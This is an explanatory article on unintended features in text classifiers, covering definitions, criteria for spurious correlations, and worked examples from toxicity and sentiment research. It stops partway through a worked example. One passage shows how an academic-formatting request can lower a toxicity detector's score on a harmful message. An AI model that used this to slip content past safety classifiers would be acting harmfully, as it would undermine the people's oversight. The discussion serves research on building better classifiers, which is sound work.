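# Unintended features in text classifiers: what they are, how to find them, and how limiting their use affects generalisation

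## What an unintended feature is

In text classification, an unintended feature is a concept or pattern in a text that should not influence the category a classifier assigns, even if it predicts that category well in the training data. For example, the name of the hospital in a patient's record can predict pneumonia, because some hospitals see far more pneumonia than others, but it is not a symptom. Classifiers readily pick up such features, and since at least 2017 researchers have worked on finding them and making classifiers depend on them less. Much of this work rests on the hope that a classifier that ignores these features will do better on texts unlike its training data, but this happens only some of the time.

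### How a text classifier works

A text classifier assigns a text a label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, one of several diseases, or one of several professions. For example, a toxicity detector for a chatbot labels each user message "toxic" or "harmless". Its developers train it on messages that already have the correct label.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, built a detector of this kind. A language model first turns each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content of the text. The classifier that works on the embedding can then be very simple. Wu and colleagues used logistic regression, which has one weight for each number in the embedding, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. A fixed curve converts the score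 into the probability that the message is toxic:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

Here x is the embedding and θ is the list of weights. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of +2 gives 88%, and a score of −2 gives 12%.

Training means choosing the weights. Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

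minimise over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The label yᵢ is the correct label for example i. The loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The classifier can learn any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether or not the pattern is a good reason for the label. Developers can steer training by adding a penalty to the loss, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. This is called regularisation. A common penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which favours small weights, but a penalty can also target reliance on particular features.

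How well a classifier works on new texts depends a good deal on where they come from. Wu and colleagues trained their toxicity detector on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and held back a fifth of the examples for checking. These held-back examples are in-distribution data because they come from the same source, with the same habits of phrasing and the same relation between features and labels. The final test used ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user queries, of which 7.33% are toxic. ToxicChat is out-of-distribution data for this detector, so a feature may be rarer or more common there than in HH-RLHF, or it may be associated with the other label.

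For example, *CausalSent* (2025), a paper on sentiment classification, reports that film reviews in the IMDB dataset that contain the word "love" are 18.4% more likely to be positive. A classifier that relies on the word will misjudge a sentence such as "I would love to have those two hours back", and its accuracy will fall on new data with more sentences like it.

### The definition and its setting

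Wu and colleagues define unintended features as "features that should not be correlated with class labels". By "feature" they mean a semantic concept that a text contains. For example, the question "How can I build a bomb?" contains the features "dangerous item" and "inquiry". They write C for the set of all features that the texts can contain, and C⁻ for the subset that the developers do not want the classifier to use.

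Any one text contains only a few members of C, but C has many more members than an embedding has entries. Each concept is therefore spread over many entries, and each entry mixes many concepts. This makes unintended features hard to remove from modern classifiers. Older classifiers took a table of hand-made features, such as word frequencies, as input, and a developer could stop a classifier from using a word by deleting its column. An embedding has no single entry for a concept such as "asks for 2,000 words", so Wu and colleagues had to extract features from the embeddings before they could penalise the classifier's weights on those in C⁻.

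A simple classifier can still rely on a feature. Embeddings are roughly additive, so the presence of a concept adds a characteristic pattern of numbers, which the classifier's weights turn into a change in the score. Suppose a harmful message has a score of +2, an 88% probability of being toxic, and the pattern for "asks for academic formatting" contributes −3. If the user adds a request for an abstract and italic headings, the score drops to −1 and the probability to 27%, even though the message is just as harmful. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any logistic regression on embeddings.

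Wu and colleagues extracted both intended and unintended features for their toxicity detector. One intended feature responds to requests for the home address of a boss or a senator, and another to questions about getting weapons or bombs onto an aircraft. Two others, one that responds to the word "According" and apparently to nothing else, and one that responds to repairs with Crazy Glue, were classed as unintended and put in C⁻. To classify the features, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the ten text excerpts that activated each feature most strongly and rated the feature's relevance to safety. The rating did not take into account the correlation between "According" and the toxic label. A feature can therefore belong to C⁻ whether or not it predicts anything, although it does harm only if the classifier uses it.

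### A judgement about the task

Anyone with a dataset can compute whether a feature correlates with a label in it, but whether the two *should* correlate is a judgement about the task that can't be made by counting.

*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on discovering spurious correlations in text, defines a spurious correlation between a label y and an attribute a as any case where P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data, meaning that the attribute changes the probability of the label. The word "gay" met this condition in the Wikipedia discussion comments on which Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a toxicity classifier. It occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am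 a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. But in a typical set of user messages, a request for help with smuggling a bomb would also meet the condition, because it covers every informative feature, including those that a toxicity detector is meant to use. The condition can therefore identify candidates, but somebody still has to decide which of them are illegitimate. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) adds a criterion for this decision by describing spurious features as ones that correlate with the label during training "but are irrelevant to the prediction task".

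A feature can predict a label without being relevant to it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied how well models can predict which texts people prefer, and needed to identify the predictive features that had nothing to do with quality. To test their procedure, they added a footnote mark, which has no bearing on how good a joke is, to 55% of the jokes in the well-received class and 15% of the rest. Ranking jokes by the mark alone then places a well-received joke above one of the others 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

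It is seldom this clear whether a real feature is unintended. Spangher and colleagues count non-idiomatic English and grammatical errors among the spurious features for predicting whether a conference accepts a paper. A reviewer could fairly reply that clear writing is part of what makes a paper good. This cannot be settled with data, because the disagreement is about what paper quality is. Spangher and colleagues accept this. They argue that even a complete map of causes and effects would only show the routes by which a feature becomes associated with a label, and that calling one of those routes illegitimate is "an argument rather than a statistic".

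A classifier also cannot work out from its training data which features its developers intended it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated the classes by shape or by size (the moons were smaller), but it used location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance once the positions changed. People expect the decision to depend on shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended feature.

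### Where the definition comes from

Wu and colleagues cite *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* for their definition. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote this note in 2024. It studies a classifier that is similar to the toxicity detector but separates harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The team noticed that the classifier gave a large weight towards "harmless" to a feature that responds to academic formatting instructions, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers". The feature was active in 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets, and a strong majority of those examples were harmless.

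Bricken and colleagues found this suspicious because the formatting did not seem relevant to whether a prompt is harmful. In a footnote, they call it "a true correlation on the training dataset" that is spurious only "for the task of creating a generalizing classifier". They do not give a general definition of an unintended feature, and they ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

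The 2025 definition, from Wu and colleagues, generalises a remark that Bricken and colleagues made about one feature, but it drops a condition. Bricken and colleagues call a correlation spurious for a classifier that has to generalise, so whether it is spurious depends on the data the classifier will meet. If harmless prompts everywhere asked for italics and harmful ones never did, the formatting feature would do no damage on their account, and deleting it did lower performance on several of their own test sets. The wording of Wu and colleagues, "should not be correlated with class labels", contains no such condition. Asking for italics does not make a prompt harmless, so under their wording the feature is unintended even if the correlation holds everywhere. Because this definition does not refer to generalisation, it does not imply that removing an unintended feature will improve generalisation,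 which has to be shown by experiment.

### Irrelevant features and sensitive features

Wu and colleagues include two kinds of feature in C⁻. Task-irrelevant features, such as the hospital or the appointment date in a diagnosis, can bias predictions and make a classifier generalise worse. Sensitive features, such as demographic data and personal identifiers, must not be used because of fairness, privacy or regulation.

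A classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature makes more errors when that feature stops correlating with the label. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia from X-ray scans at several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. A text classifier could use a hospital's name in a written record in the same way.

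Word overlap plays a similar role in textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence that follows from another tends to share words with it, so a classifier can get many examples right by checking for shared words. But "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not follow from "the judge thanked the lawyer", although both use the same words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote in 2019 that models can rely on "shallow heuristics" in this task, in which case training does little to teach them what the harder cases require.

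A sensitive feature, such as gender, can be unintended even if it predicts the label reliably. The standard example is predicting a person's profession from an online biography. A widely used dataset for this task holds more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) describes how a classifier recognises the surgeons in this dataset more often when their biographies say "he" than when they say "she". In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found that such gender gaps correlate with existing gender imbalances in the professions. If most surgeons are men, gender helps predict who is a surgeon, and it may continue to do so in new data. Developers may still want to exclude it, since a classifier that uses gender to screen candidates could deepen the imbalance. Removing the obvious signs of gender may not be enough. When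 De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and pronouns from the biographies, some of the bias remained because other words acted as proxies for gender.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss a harder case from toxicity detection. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups have a real and stable correlation with toxicity. A detector that uses this correlation will flag harmless messages that mention the groups, including messages by their own members. Any representative sample of online comments will contain the correlation for as long as the abuse continues, so the phrase "should not be correlated" fits badly if read as a claim about the data. The detector, however, should not treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Wu and colleagues' description of C⁻, as the features that developers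 do not want the classifier to build on, covers this case, and their shorter definition is best read the same way, as a rule for the classifier.

The two kinds of feature also need different measures of success. Excluding an irrelevant feature should improve accuracy on data where its correlation with the label fails. If it never does, there was little practical reason to exclude the feature. Excluding a sensitive feature that predicts reliably may reduce accuracy, and a developer can knowingly accept that loss. Which kind a feature belongs to can depend on the task. A person's sex is sensitive information in both medicine and hiring, but it is medically relevant to many diagnoses and irrelevant to shortlisting job applicants.

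### Older names for the problem

Every classifier is biased in the sense used by Dixon and colleagues, since a toxicity classifier is supposed to score toxic comments higher than others. They call the bias "unintended" if the classifier also discriminates by something else, such as the gender of the people a comment mentions. For their measurements, they used a narrower definition, under which a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. This definition concerns a model's performance, whereas Wu and colleagues classify features before any model has used them. Dixon and colleagues also distinguished bias from unfairness, which depends on the application. If a classifier scores comments containing "gay" too high, it treats their writers unfairly when a website deletes high-scoring comments. The same classifier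 may harm nobody if moderators use the scores only to sort comments for review and then publish the whole batch at once.

Geirhos and colleagues, who use the term "shortcut learning", define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on in-distribution test data but fails out of distribution. Shortcuts and unintended features largely overlap, and the hospital token and the position of the stars are examples of both. Unlike a shortcut, though, an unintended feature does not have to fail out of distribution. If gender predicted profession equally well in every dataset a classifier was used on, a rule based on it would not be a shortcut, but developers could still have good reason to put gender in C⁻.

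## Deciding which features should not matter

Developers need a way to decide which features are unintended before they can stop a classifier from using them. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and recorded the reasons given in each for objecting to them. In 44% of the papers, the reason was that the correlation fails to carry over to new data. Other reasons concerned relevance to the task (36%), harm (28%), and what a person doing the same task would use (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the textbook definition from statistics, in which a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

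Several of these reasons are too loose to apply to a particular feature. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so "fails to generalise" means little until somebody names the data, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do. Appeals to what a person would use have a similar gap, because people differ. Four criteria are definite enough to try out on single words: a statistical one, a causal one, one based on necessity and sufficiency, and a written rubric. (A fifth, whether a correlation is unstable from one data source to another, needs several datasets.)

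### Treating every single-feature correlation as spurious

The statistical criterion comes from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in a language-understanding task, no single feature should give any information about the label on its own. For a task with two labels, this means

P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ

where xᵢ is usually the presence of a word. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. Their reason is that context can reverse the effect of any word. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a metaphor, and a competent reader takes the whole sentence into account before deciding whether a review is favourable. On this view, the information about the label lies in how words combine, and a classifier that leans on "amazing" alone has learned how often reviewers use the word, which is a different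 thing from learning how English expresses approval.

Real datasets never meet the condition, and Gardner and colleagues give a simple model of why. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews at the source. A person collecting reviews discards each negative review that contains it with probability r, and draws another. Of every 100 reviews with the word, the 50 positive ones all survive, but only 50(1 − r) of the negative ones do. The positive share is then

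P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 if r is 0, about 0.56 if r is 0.2, and 1 if r is 1. Gardner and colleagues use the discarding to represent anything that skews a collection, such as instructions that prime crowdworkers to use certain phrases. They do not think people literally work this way.

Collecting more data in the same way leaves the skew where it was and makes it easier to detect. Their test for a skewed word is

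z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where p̂ is the observed share of positive labels among the n examples that contain the word. With r = 0.2, z is about 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be chance, and about 11 after 10,000. Anyone who tests a whole vocabulary needs a strict threshold. For 28,000 words and an overall error rate of 1%, it is a z of about 5, which this word would pass after roughly 2,000 occurrences. Larger datasets therefore contain more words with statistically significant correlations, even if the people who made them were no more biased.

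Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for textual inference. Each pair is labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Many words failed, including some that seem innocuous, such as "there" and "near" for entailment and "for" and "to" for neutral. Classifiers had learned these correlations. Given only a single word, a model trained on SNLI assigned entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 most skewed words than for the 50 least skewed. The gap was only 2.2 points for a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figures may not carry over to words in full sentences.

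They also worked out how to repair a dataset by editing its examples. Under strong independence assumptions, the practical way is to make edits that flip the label about half the time for each feature they touch. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, edits flipped the label 43% of the time for the median word, and after editing, almost no words were significantly skewed towards "yes". In a set of film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the edited reviews were as skewed as the originals.

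This criterion works best for auditing a dataset, because it needs no prior opinion about any word and finds correlations too weak for a person to notice. It is too strict as a rule for what a classifier may use. Gardner and colleagues say that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately, but they want to control for it when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Most people who build a spam filter or a toxicity detector only want accurate classification.

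Even as a test of understanding, the criterion doesn't settle how long a combination of words it should cover. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the criterion. A classifier can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. If single words are suspect because context can reverse their meaning, so are pairs of words, and then triples. But a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text contains nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate length would avoid both problems.

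Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want to find it. Writers leave much of their meaning unstated, and readers fill it in with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but readers would understand less without them. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think a model should not rely on even when it is uncertain.

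### Asking whether the feature changes the label

"Pizza" and "amazing" may both correlate with positive reviews, and the statistical criterion does not distinguish between them. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that they differ in an obvious way. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. This suggests a causal criterion, under which a feature is unintended if changing it, with the rest of the text held fixed, would not change the correct label. The label is then counterfactually invariant to the feature.

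Eisenstein compares the two criteria in a toy grammar that generates short restaurant reviews. Each review names a food, then has a linking phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", then an adjective. The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the adjective. A number α between −1 and 1 controls how often each food goes with each sentiment:

| Food and sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
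| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.4 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.6, half of the reviews are about pizza and four-fifths of those are positive, so P(positive | pizza) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review would not change its sentiment. The food predicts the label but has no effect on it, which makes this a classic spurious correlation. The correlation can also change from place to place. If the classifier is used in a city where reviewers prefer sushi and α is −0.6, P(positive | pizza) drops to 0.2, and a classifier that relied on the food will be wrong most of the time.

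Two more numbers control negation. β₊ is the share of positive reviews with a plain "was", and β₋ is the same share for negative reviews. The remaining reviews reach the same sentiment by negating the opposite adjective. In 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, three settings give these counts:

| Wording | Sentiment | β₊ = β₋ = 0.9 | β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.1 | β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
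| was delicious | positive | 450 | 450 | 250 |
| wasn't disappointing | positive | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| was disappointing | negative | 450 | 50 | 250 |
| wasn't delicious | negative | 50 | 450 | 250 |

When both shares are 0.9, "wasn't" occurs in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, so it gives no information about the label. "Delicious" is highly informative, since 450 of the 500 reviews that contain it are positive. To satisfy Gardner and colleagues, somebody could remove that correlation by collecting far more negative "wasn't delicious" reviews, as in the next column. But then nine out of ten reviews with "wasn't" are negative, so negation predicts the label instead. The features are all individually uninformative only when both shares are exactly 0.5, and α is 0. Even then, changing "was delicious" to "was disappointing" turns a positive review into a negative one.

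The two criteria can therefore disagree. A feature may be informative without affecting the label, like the food, or affect the label without being informative, like the adjective in the last column. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on the first kind. He expects these correlations to break more often than others, because the frequency of words and topics varies widely between sources, while the meanings of words seldom do. "Delicious" would mislead a classifier the way "pizza" did only if reviewers started using it to mean something else.

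The causal criterion works best for features that can be swapped cleanly. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) applied it by replacing words they judged causal with their antonyms and giving the new text the opposite label. Ordinary classifiers were 10–37% less accurate on texts that people had rewritten to change the label than on the originals. The classifiers had evidently been relying on words that stayed the same.

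It is harder to apply when the feature is entangled with the rest of the text. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the criterion into a requirement on the classifier f. Let Z be the information that should not influence predictions, and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. Then f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

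f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a predictor of star ratings should not change its answer if "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, is replaced with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances. The requirement is precise once Z is given, but Veitch and colleagues do not derive Z from anything. They describe it informally as the part of the input "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

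Even with a diagram of causes, the analyst still has to make this choice. Film genre can correlate with ratings because fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than horror fans do. It can also correlate with ratings because the dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, which most romantic comedies reach but only excellent horror films do. The first correlation would exist among viewers at large, but the second would exist only in the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) draws the same distinction for pictures of birds. Waterbirds really do appear against water more often, but a photographer's signature could go with one kind of bird merely because of how someone collected the pictures. Knowing which case applies helps predict whether the correlation will last, but whether the classifier may use genre is still what Veitch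 and colleagues call "a problem-specific judgement".

Their example of product reviews is harder still. The task is to predict how many readers will find a review helpful, and the developers do not want "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!" to get different predictions. But a very enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. Sentiment then has a causal effect on the label through the review's detail, and the developers have to decide whether predictions should reflect that effect.

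### Separating irrelevant features from necessary ones

Under the causal criterion, "not" counts as a legitimate feature, since removing it usually changes what a sentence means. Yet the correlation between negation and the contradiction label is one of the findings that first drew researchers' attention to spurious correlations in text. Eisenstein concedes that his toy model gives no reason to treat "wasn't" differently from the adjective, because both affect the sentiment.

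Joshi, Pan and He (2022) deal with this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* by splitting the causal question in two. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, in texts that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in texts that have neither. A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS. The word "not" has a high PN for contradiction, because many contradictions disappear without it, but a low PS, because adding it to an arbitrary pair of sentences does not reliably make them contradict each other.

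Both quantities are averages over contexts, so they have exceptions. The word "Titanic" is normally irrelevant to the sentiment of a review of that film, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in a different word, then judged by hand whether the label had changed. The estimated PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. With a sample of only 20 examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is not meaningful, but both are clearly above 0.

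They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of any feature, which would make all features spurious to some degree. This is close to Gardner and colleagues' starting point. Unlike Gardner and colleagues, they also distinguish features by their PN, which changes what a developer should do. A classifier should ignore irrelevant features altogether but use necessary ones, though only in combination with the rest of the text.

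Joshi and colleagues then tested whether the usual remedies work equally well on both kinds. Their irrelevant feature was a "!!" that they added to a quarter of the examples in MNLI, another inference dataset, so that 90% of the examples with the mark were neutral. Their main necessary feature was word overlap. They compared three things:

- **Balancing the data.** They selected training examples so that the feature no longer predicted the label, trained a model only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on both groups. For "!!", accuracy was about the same in both. For word overlap it was not. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially where the correct answer was entailment.
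- **Deleting the feature from the embedding.** They repeatedly trained a simple detector for the feature and removed the direction in the embedding that the detector used. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was largely gone, and accuracy on the inference task had fallen sharply for the pairs with high overlap that were not entailments. Deleting "!!" made no significant difference to accuracy.
- **Looking for the feature after debiasing.** They measured how easily a detector could recover the feature, on a scale where higher means easier. Word overlap scored 3.5 after ordinary training and between 3.6 and 4.7 after four debiasing methods. "!!" scored 47.6 after ordinary training and 10.2 after balancing.

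Sentence pairs with high and low word overlap require different skills, which explains the results on balancing. When two sentences share most of their words, the label often depends on a small difference, such as "whole week" and "entire week". When they share few words, the label may depend on knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels within each group does not teach a model the skill that the other group requires.

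The comparison calls for some caution, because an artificial mark at the end of a sentence differs from word overlap in many ways besides whether the task requires it, and may simply be easier to remove. The results for "!!" also varied across methods. Its score fell to 14.7 under a method that trains for the group with the worst performance, but stayed close to its starting value, at 42.9 and 48.5, under two methods that give more weight to examples the feature fails to predict.

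A synthetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues avoids the first problem by using the same feature, the presence of the symbol 2 in a ten-symbol sequence, in two tasks. In the first task, the label is 1 if the first two symbols match, so the 2 is irrelevant. In the second, the presence of a 2 reverses that label, so the 2 is necessary. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to detect in models trained on the first task but stayed easy to detect in models trained on the second, even with no correlation left. Because the feature is the same in both tasks, its necessity in the second probably explains the difference. This is the best evidence that irrelevant and necessary features need different treatment.

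Testing is also harder when a feature is necessary for the task. HANS, a test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, consists of sentence pairs with complete word overlap, some of which are not entailments. RoBERTa, a large model, got only 56.2% of the non-entailments right, compared with 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments from MNLI. The HANS pairs require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so a low score reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar. Tests of irrelevant features avoid this problem, because a tester can replace the feature and check that the prediction doesn't change.

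These definitions concern the correct label, and they no longer serve their purpose if a model's own output replaces it. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) borrows the terms for a training method. The method sets one entry of a classifier's internal representation to zero, measures how the predicted probabilities change, and trains the last layer to favour entries that score as both necessary and sufficient. This needs no human judgement for each feature, but it measures what the classifier uses. If a classifier has learned that pizza means a good review, removing "pizza" will change its prediction, and the feature will look necessary. Zhou and Zhu counter this by giving more weight to groups of examples that a first model got wrong, so the protection against such features comes from the weighting as much as from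 the causal score.

### Judging relevance by a written rubric

Wu and colleagues had a language model rate the relevance of features as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No", using rubrics from earlier work on each task. This is a semantic criterion, because the ratings depend on what a feature means.

A rubric has two advantages over the other criteria. It can cover tens of thousands of features without anyone editing and relabelling texts for each. It can also include explicit rules about sensitive features. For example, the policy that a hiring classifier must not consider gender can be written into a rubric, but it cannot be derived from conditional probabilities.

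Its weakness is that the verdict on a feature depends on wording and on the cutoff the developers choose. Wu and colleagues use two cutoffs. The main text of their paper counts a feature as unintended unless it is rated "Yes", whereas an appendix counts only features rated below "Probably". Features rated "Probably" are therefore unintended under the first rule but acceptable under the second, and the difference could be large in a set of 65,536 features.

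Individual ratings can be doubtful too. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people find more helpful, one feature responded to excerpts about a Japanese mayonnaise, the video game *Diablo II*, Tina Turner's autobiography and iron-containing products for infants. The rater summarised these as references to diverse cultural items and judged them relevant to helpfulness. The excerpts look more like a loose mix of product names and titles, and it is hard to see why mentioning them would make a reply better.

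A rubric about topics also tends to miss words that matter only in combination. If a feature's ten excerpts share only the word "not" and don't mention harm, a rater who follows a safety rubric would probably mark the feature "No". But "I want to hurt him" and "I do not want to hurt him" should get different scores. The rater would have classed what Joshi and colleagues call a necessary feature as irrelevant, and deleting it could do the kind of damage they found for word overlap.

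### Four hard cases

The criteria give different answers for four features that come up often in this research:

| Feature and task | Statistical | Causal | Necessity and sufficiency | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicious" in sentiment | Unintended if correlated | Intended | Necessary, not sufficient | Relevant |
| "Not" in inference | Unintended if correlated | Intended | Necessary, not sufficient | Depends on the wording |
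| Identity term in toxicity | Unintended if correlated | Depends on the sentence | Varies with context | Depends on the policy |
| Actor's name in a film review | Unintended if correlated | Unintended, with exceptions | Usually neither | Irrelevant |

"Delicious" is the easiest case. Three of the criteria support using it, and the statistical one rules it out only because that criterion is a standard for tests of understanding. A classifier that treats "delicious" as favourable will sometimes misread "wasn't delicious", and the remedy is to teach the classifier negation.

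A classifier should use the word "not", but only in combination with other features. Predicting "contradiction" whenever "not" appears is a mistake, but the classifier needs the word to distinguish "will grow" from "will not grow". Putting "not" on a list of unintended features to prevent that mistake could therefore leave the classifier unable to tell the two phrases apart.

An actor's name seems the clearest candidate for exclusion. Eisenstein says that sentiment should be invariant to the identities of the actors, though not independent of them, since some actors appear in better films. An exception is when the name itself expresses an opinion, as when a reviewer compares a performance with that of someone famously good or bad. A classifier used to identify a reviewer's opinion should ignore the cast, but one used only to predict the star rating as accurately as possible might reasonably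 include it.

Identity terms are the hardest features to decide on, because the result of the causal test depends on the sentence. Replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" leaves a harmless sentence harmless. Replacing "immigrants" with "burglars" in "Immigrants should be locked up" turns an attack on a group into an ordinary opinion about crime. The identity term is necessary only in the attack, so its average effect over all contexts does not describe either case accurately. A rater with a rubric for hate speech could defensibly call mentions of minority groups relevant, since hate speech must have a target, or irrelevant, since a mention alone harms nobody. Veitch and colleagues point out that when Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, their requirement is the same as counterfactual fairness, a standard from research on discrimination. They leave open whether adopting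 it is ethically sound.

### An order of questions

The criteria are more useful in sequence than as rivals. A developer can use the test of Gardner and colleagues to collect candidates, and then ask of each one:

1. What is the label meant to record, and on which texts will people use the classifier?
2. Does fairness, privacy or the law require the classifier to ignore this feature, however well it predicts?
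3. If someone changed the feature in realistic texts and left the rest alone, how often would the correct label change?
4. Could the feature's correlation with the label be different in the texts that the classifier will meet?

The developer has to define the classifier's purpose first because it determines what "correct" means in the third question. A feature that fails the second question goes on the list of features that should not matter, regardless of the other answers. If changing a feature would almost never change the correct label, the feature is irrelevant and the developer can try to remove its influence. If changing it would often change the label, removal is likely to do harm, and it makes more sense to collect examples in which the feature combines with other words in unfamiliar ways. The developer can use the fourth question to prioritise among the irrelevant features, since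 relying on one whose correlation is stable reduces accuracy only slightly.

A toxicity classifier should not treat the mention of an identity term alone as toxic, but it must still be able to recognise the target of an attack. This second requirement involves a combination of features, so a method that can only switch single features on or off cannot express it.

None of the four questions can be answered from the training data alone, which supports Eisenstein's conclusion that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without domain knowledge. The statistical criterion comes closest to an exception, since anyone can calculate P(y | xᵢ) without knowing the language. But it flags nearly every feature in a large dataset, and someone still has to choose whether to count words or pairs of words, which Gardner and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". The causal criteria require the correct label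 for a text that does not exist yet. Joshi and colleagues automated the rewriting, but they had to supply the labels themselves.

An expert does not have to examine every feature. In Wu and colleagues' method, people wrote a rubric once for each task, and a language model supplied the rest of the knowledge from its training. This greatly reduces the human work needed to apply domain knowledge, but it introduces errors, like the one about mayonnaise and video games, that only someone who knows what a helpful reply looks like would catch.

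## Why classifiers use unintended features, and when using them less helps

Ordinary training only lowers the average loss, so it reinforces unintended features as readily as intended ones. An example with two features shows how this happens and when it does harm.

### Two features that predict the label

Suppose a toxicity detector receives only two features of each message. The intended feature is whether the message asks for something dangerous, and it predicts the correct label 80% of the time. The unintended feature is whether the message asks for academic formatting. Predicting "harmless" when it does and "toxic" when it doesn't is correct 90% of the time. Half of the messages are toxic, and the two features are independent among messages with the same label.

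Write each feature as +1 if it points to "toxic" and −1 if it points to "harmless". The intended feature is right four times as often as it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 4. The unintended feature multiplies them by 9. Logistic regression adds up logarithms of odds, so the weights with the lowest average loss are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 9 = 2.20:

score = 1.39 × intended + 2.20 × unintended

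In 1,000 messages, this gives:

| Intended feature | Unintended feature | Messages | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 69% |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 31% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 3% |

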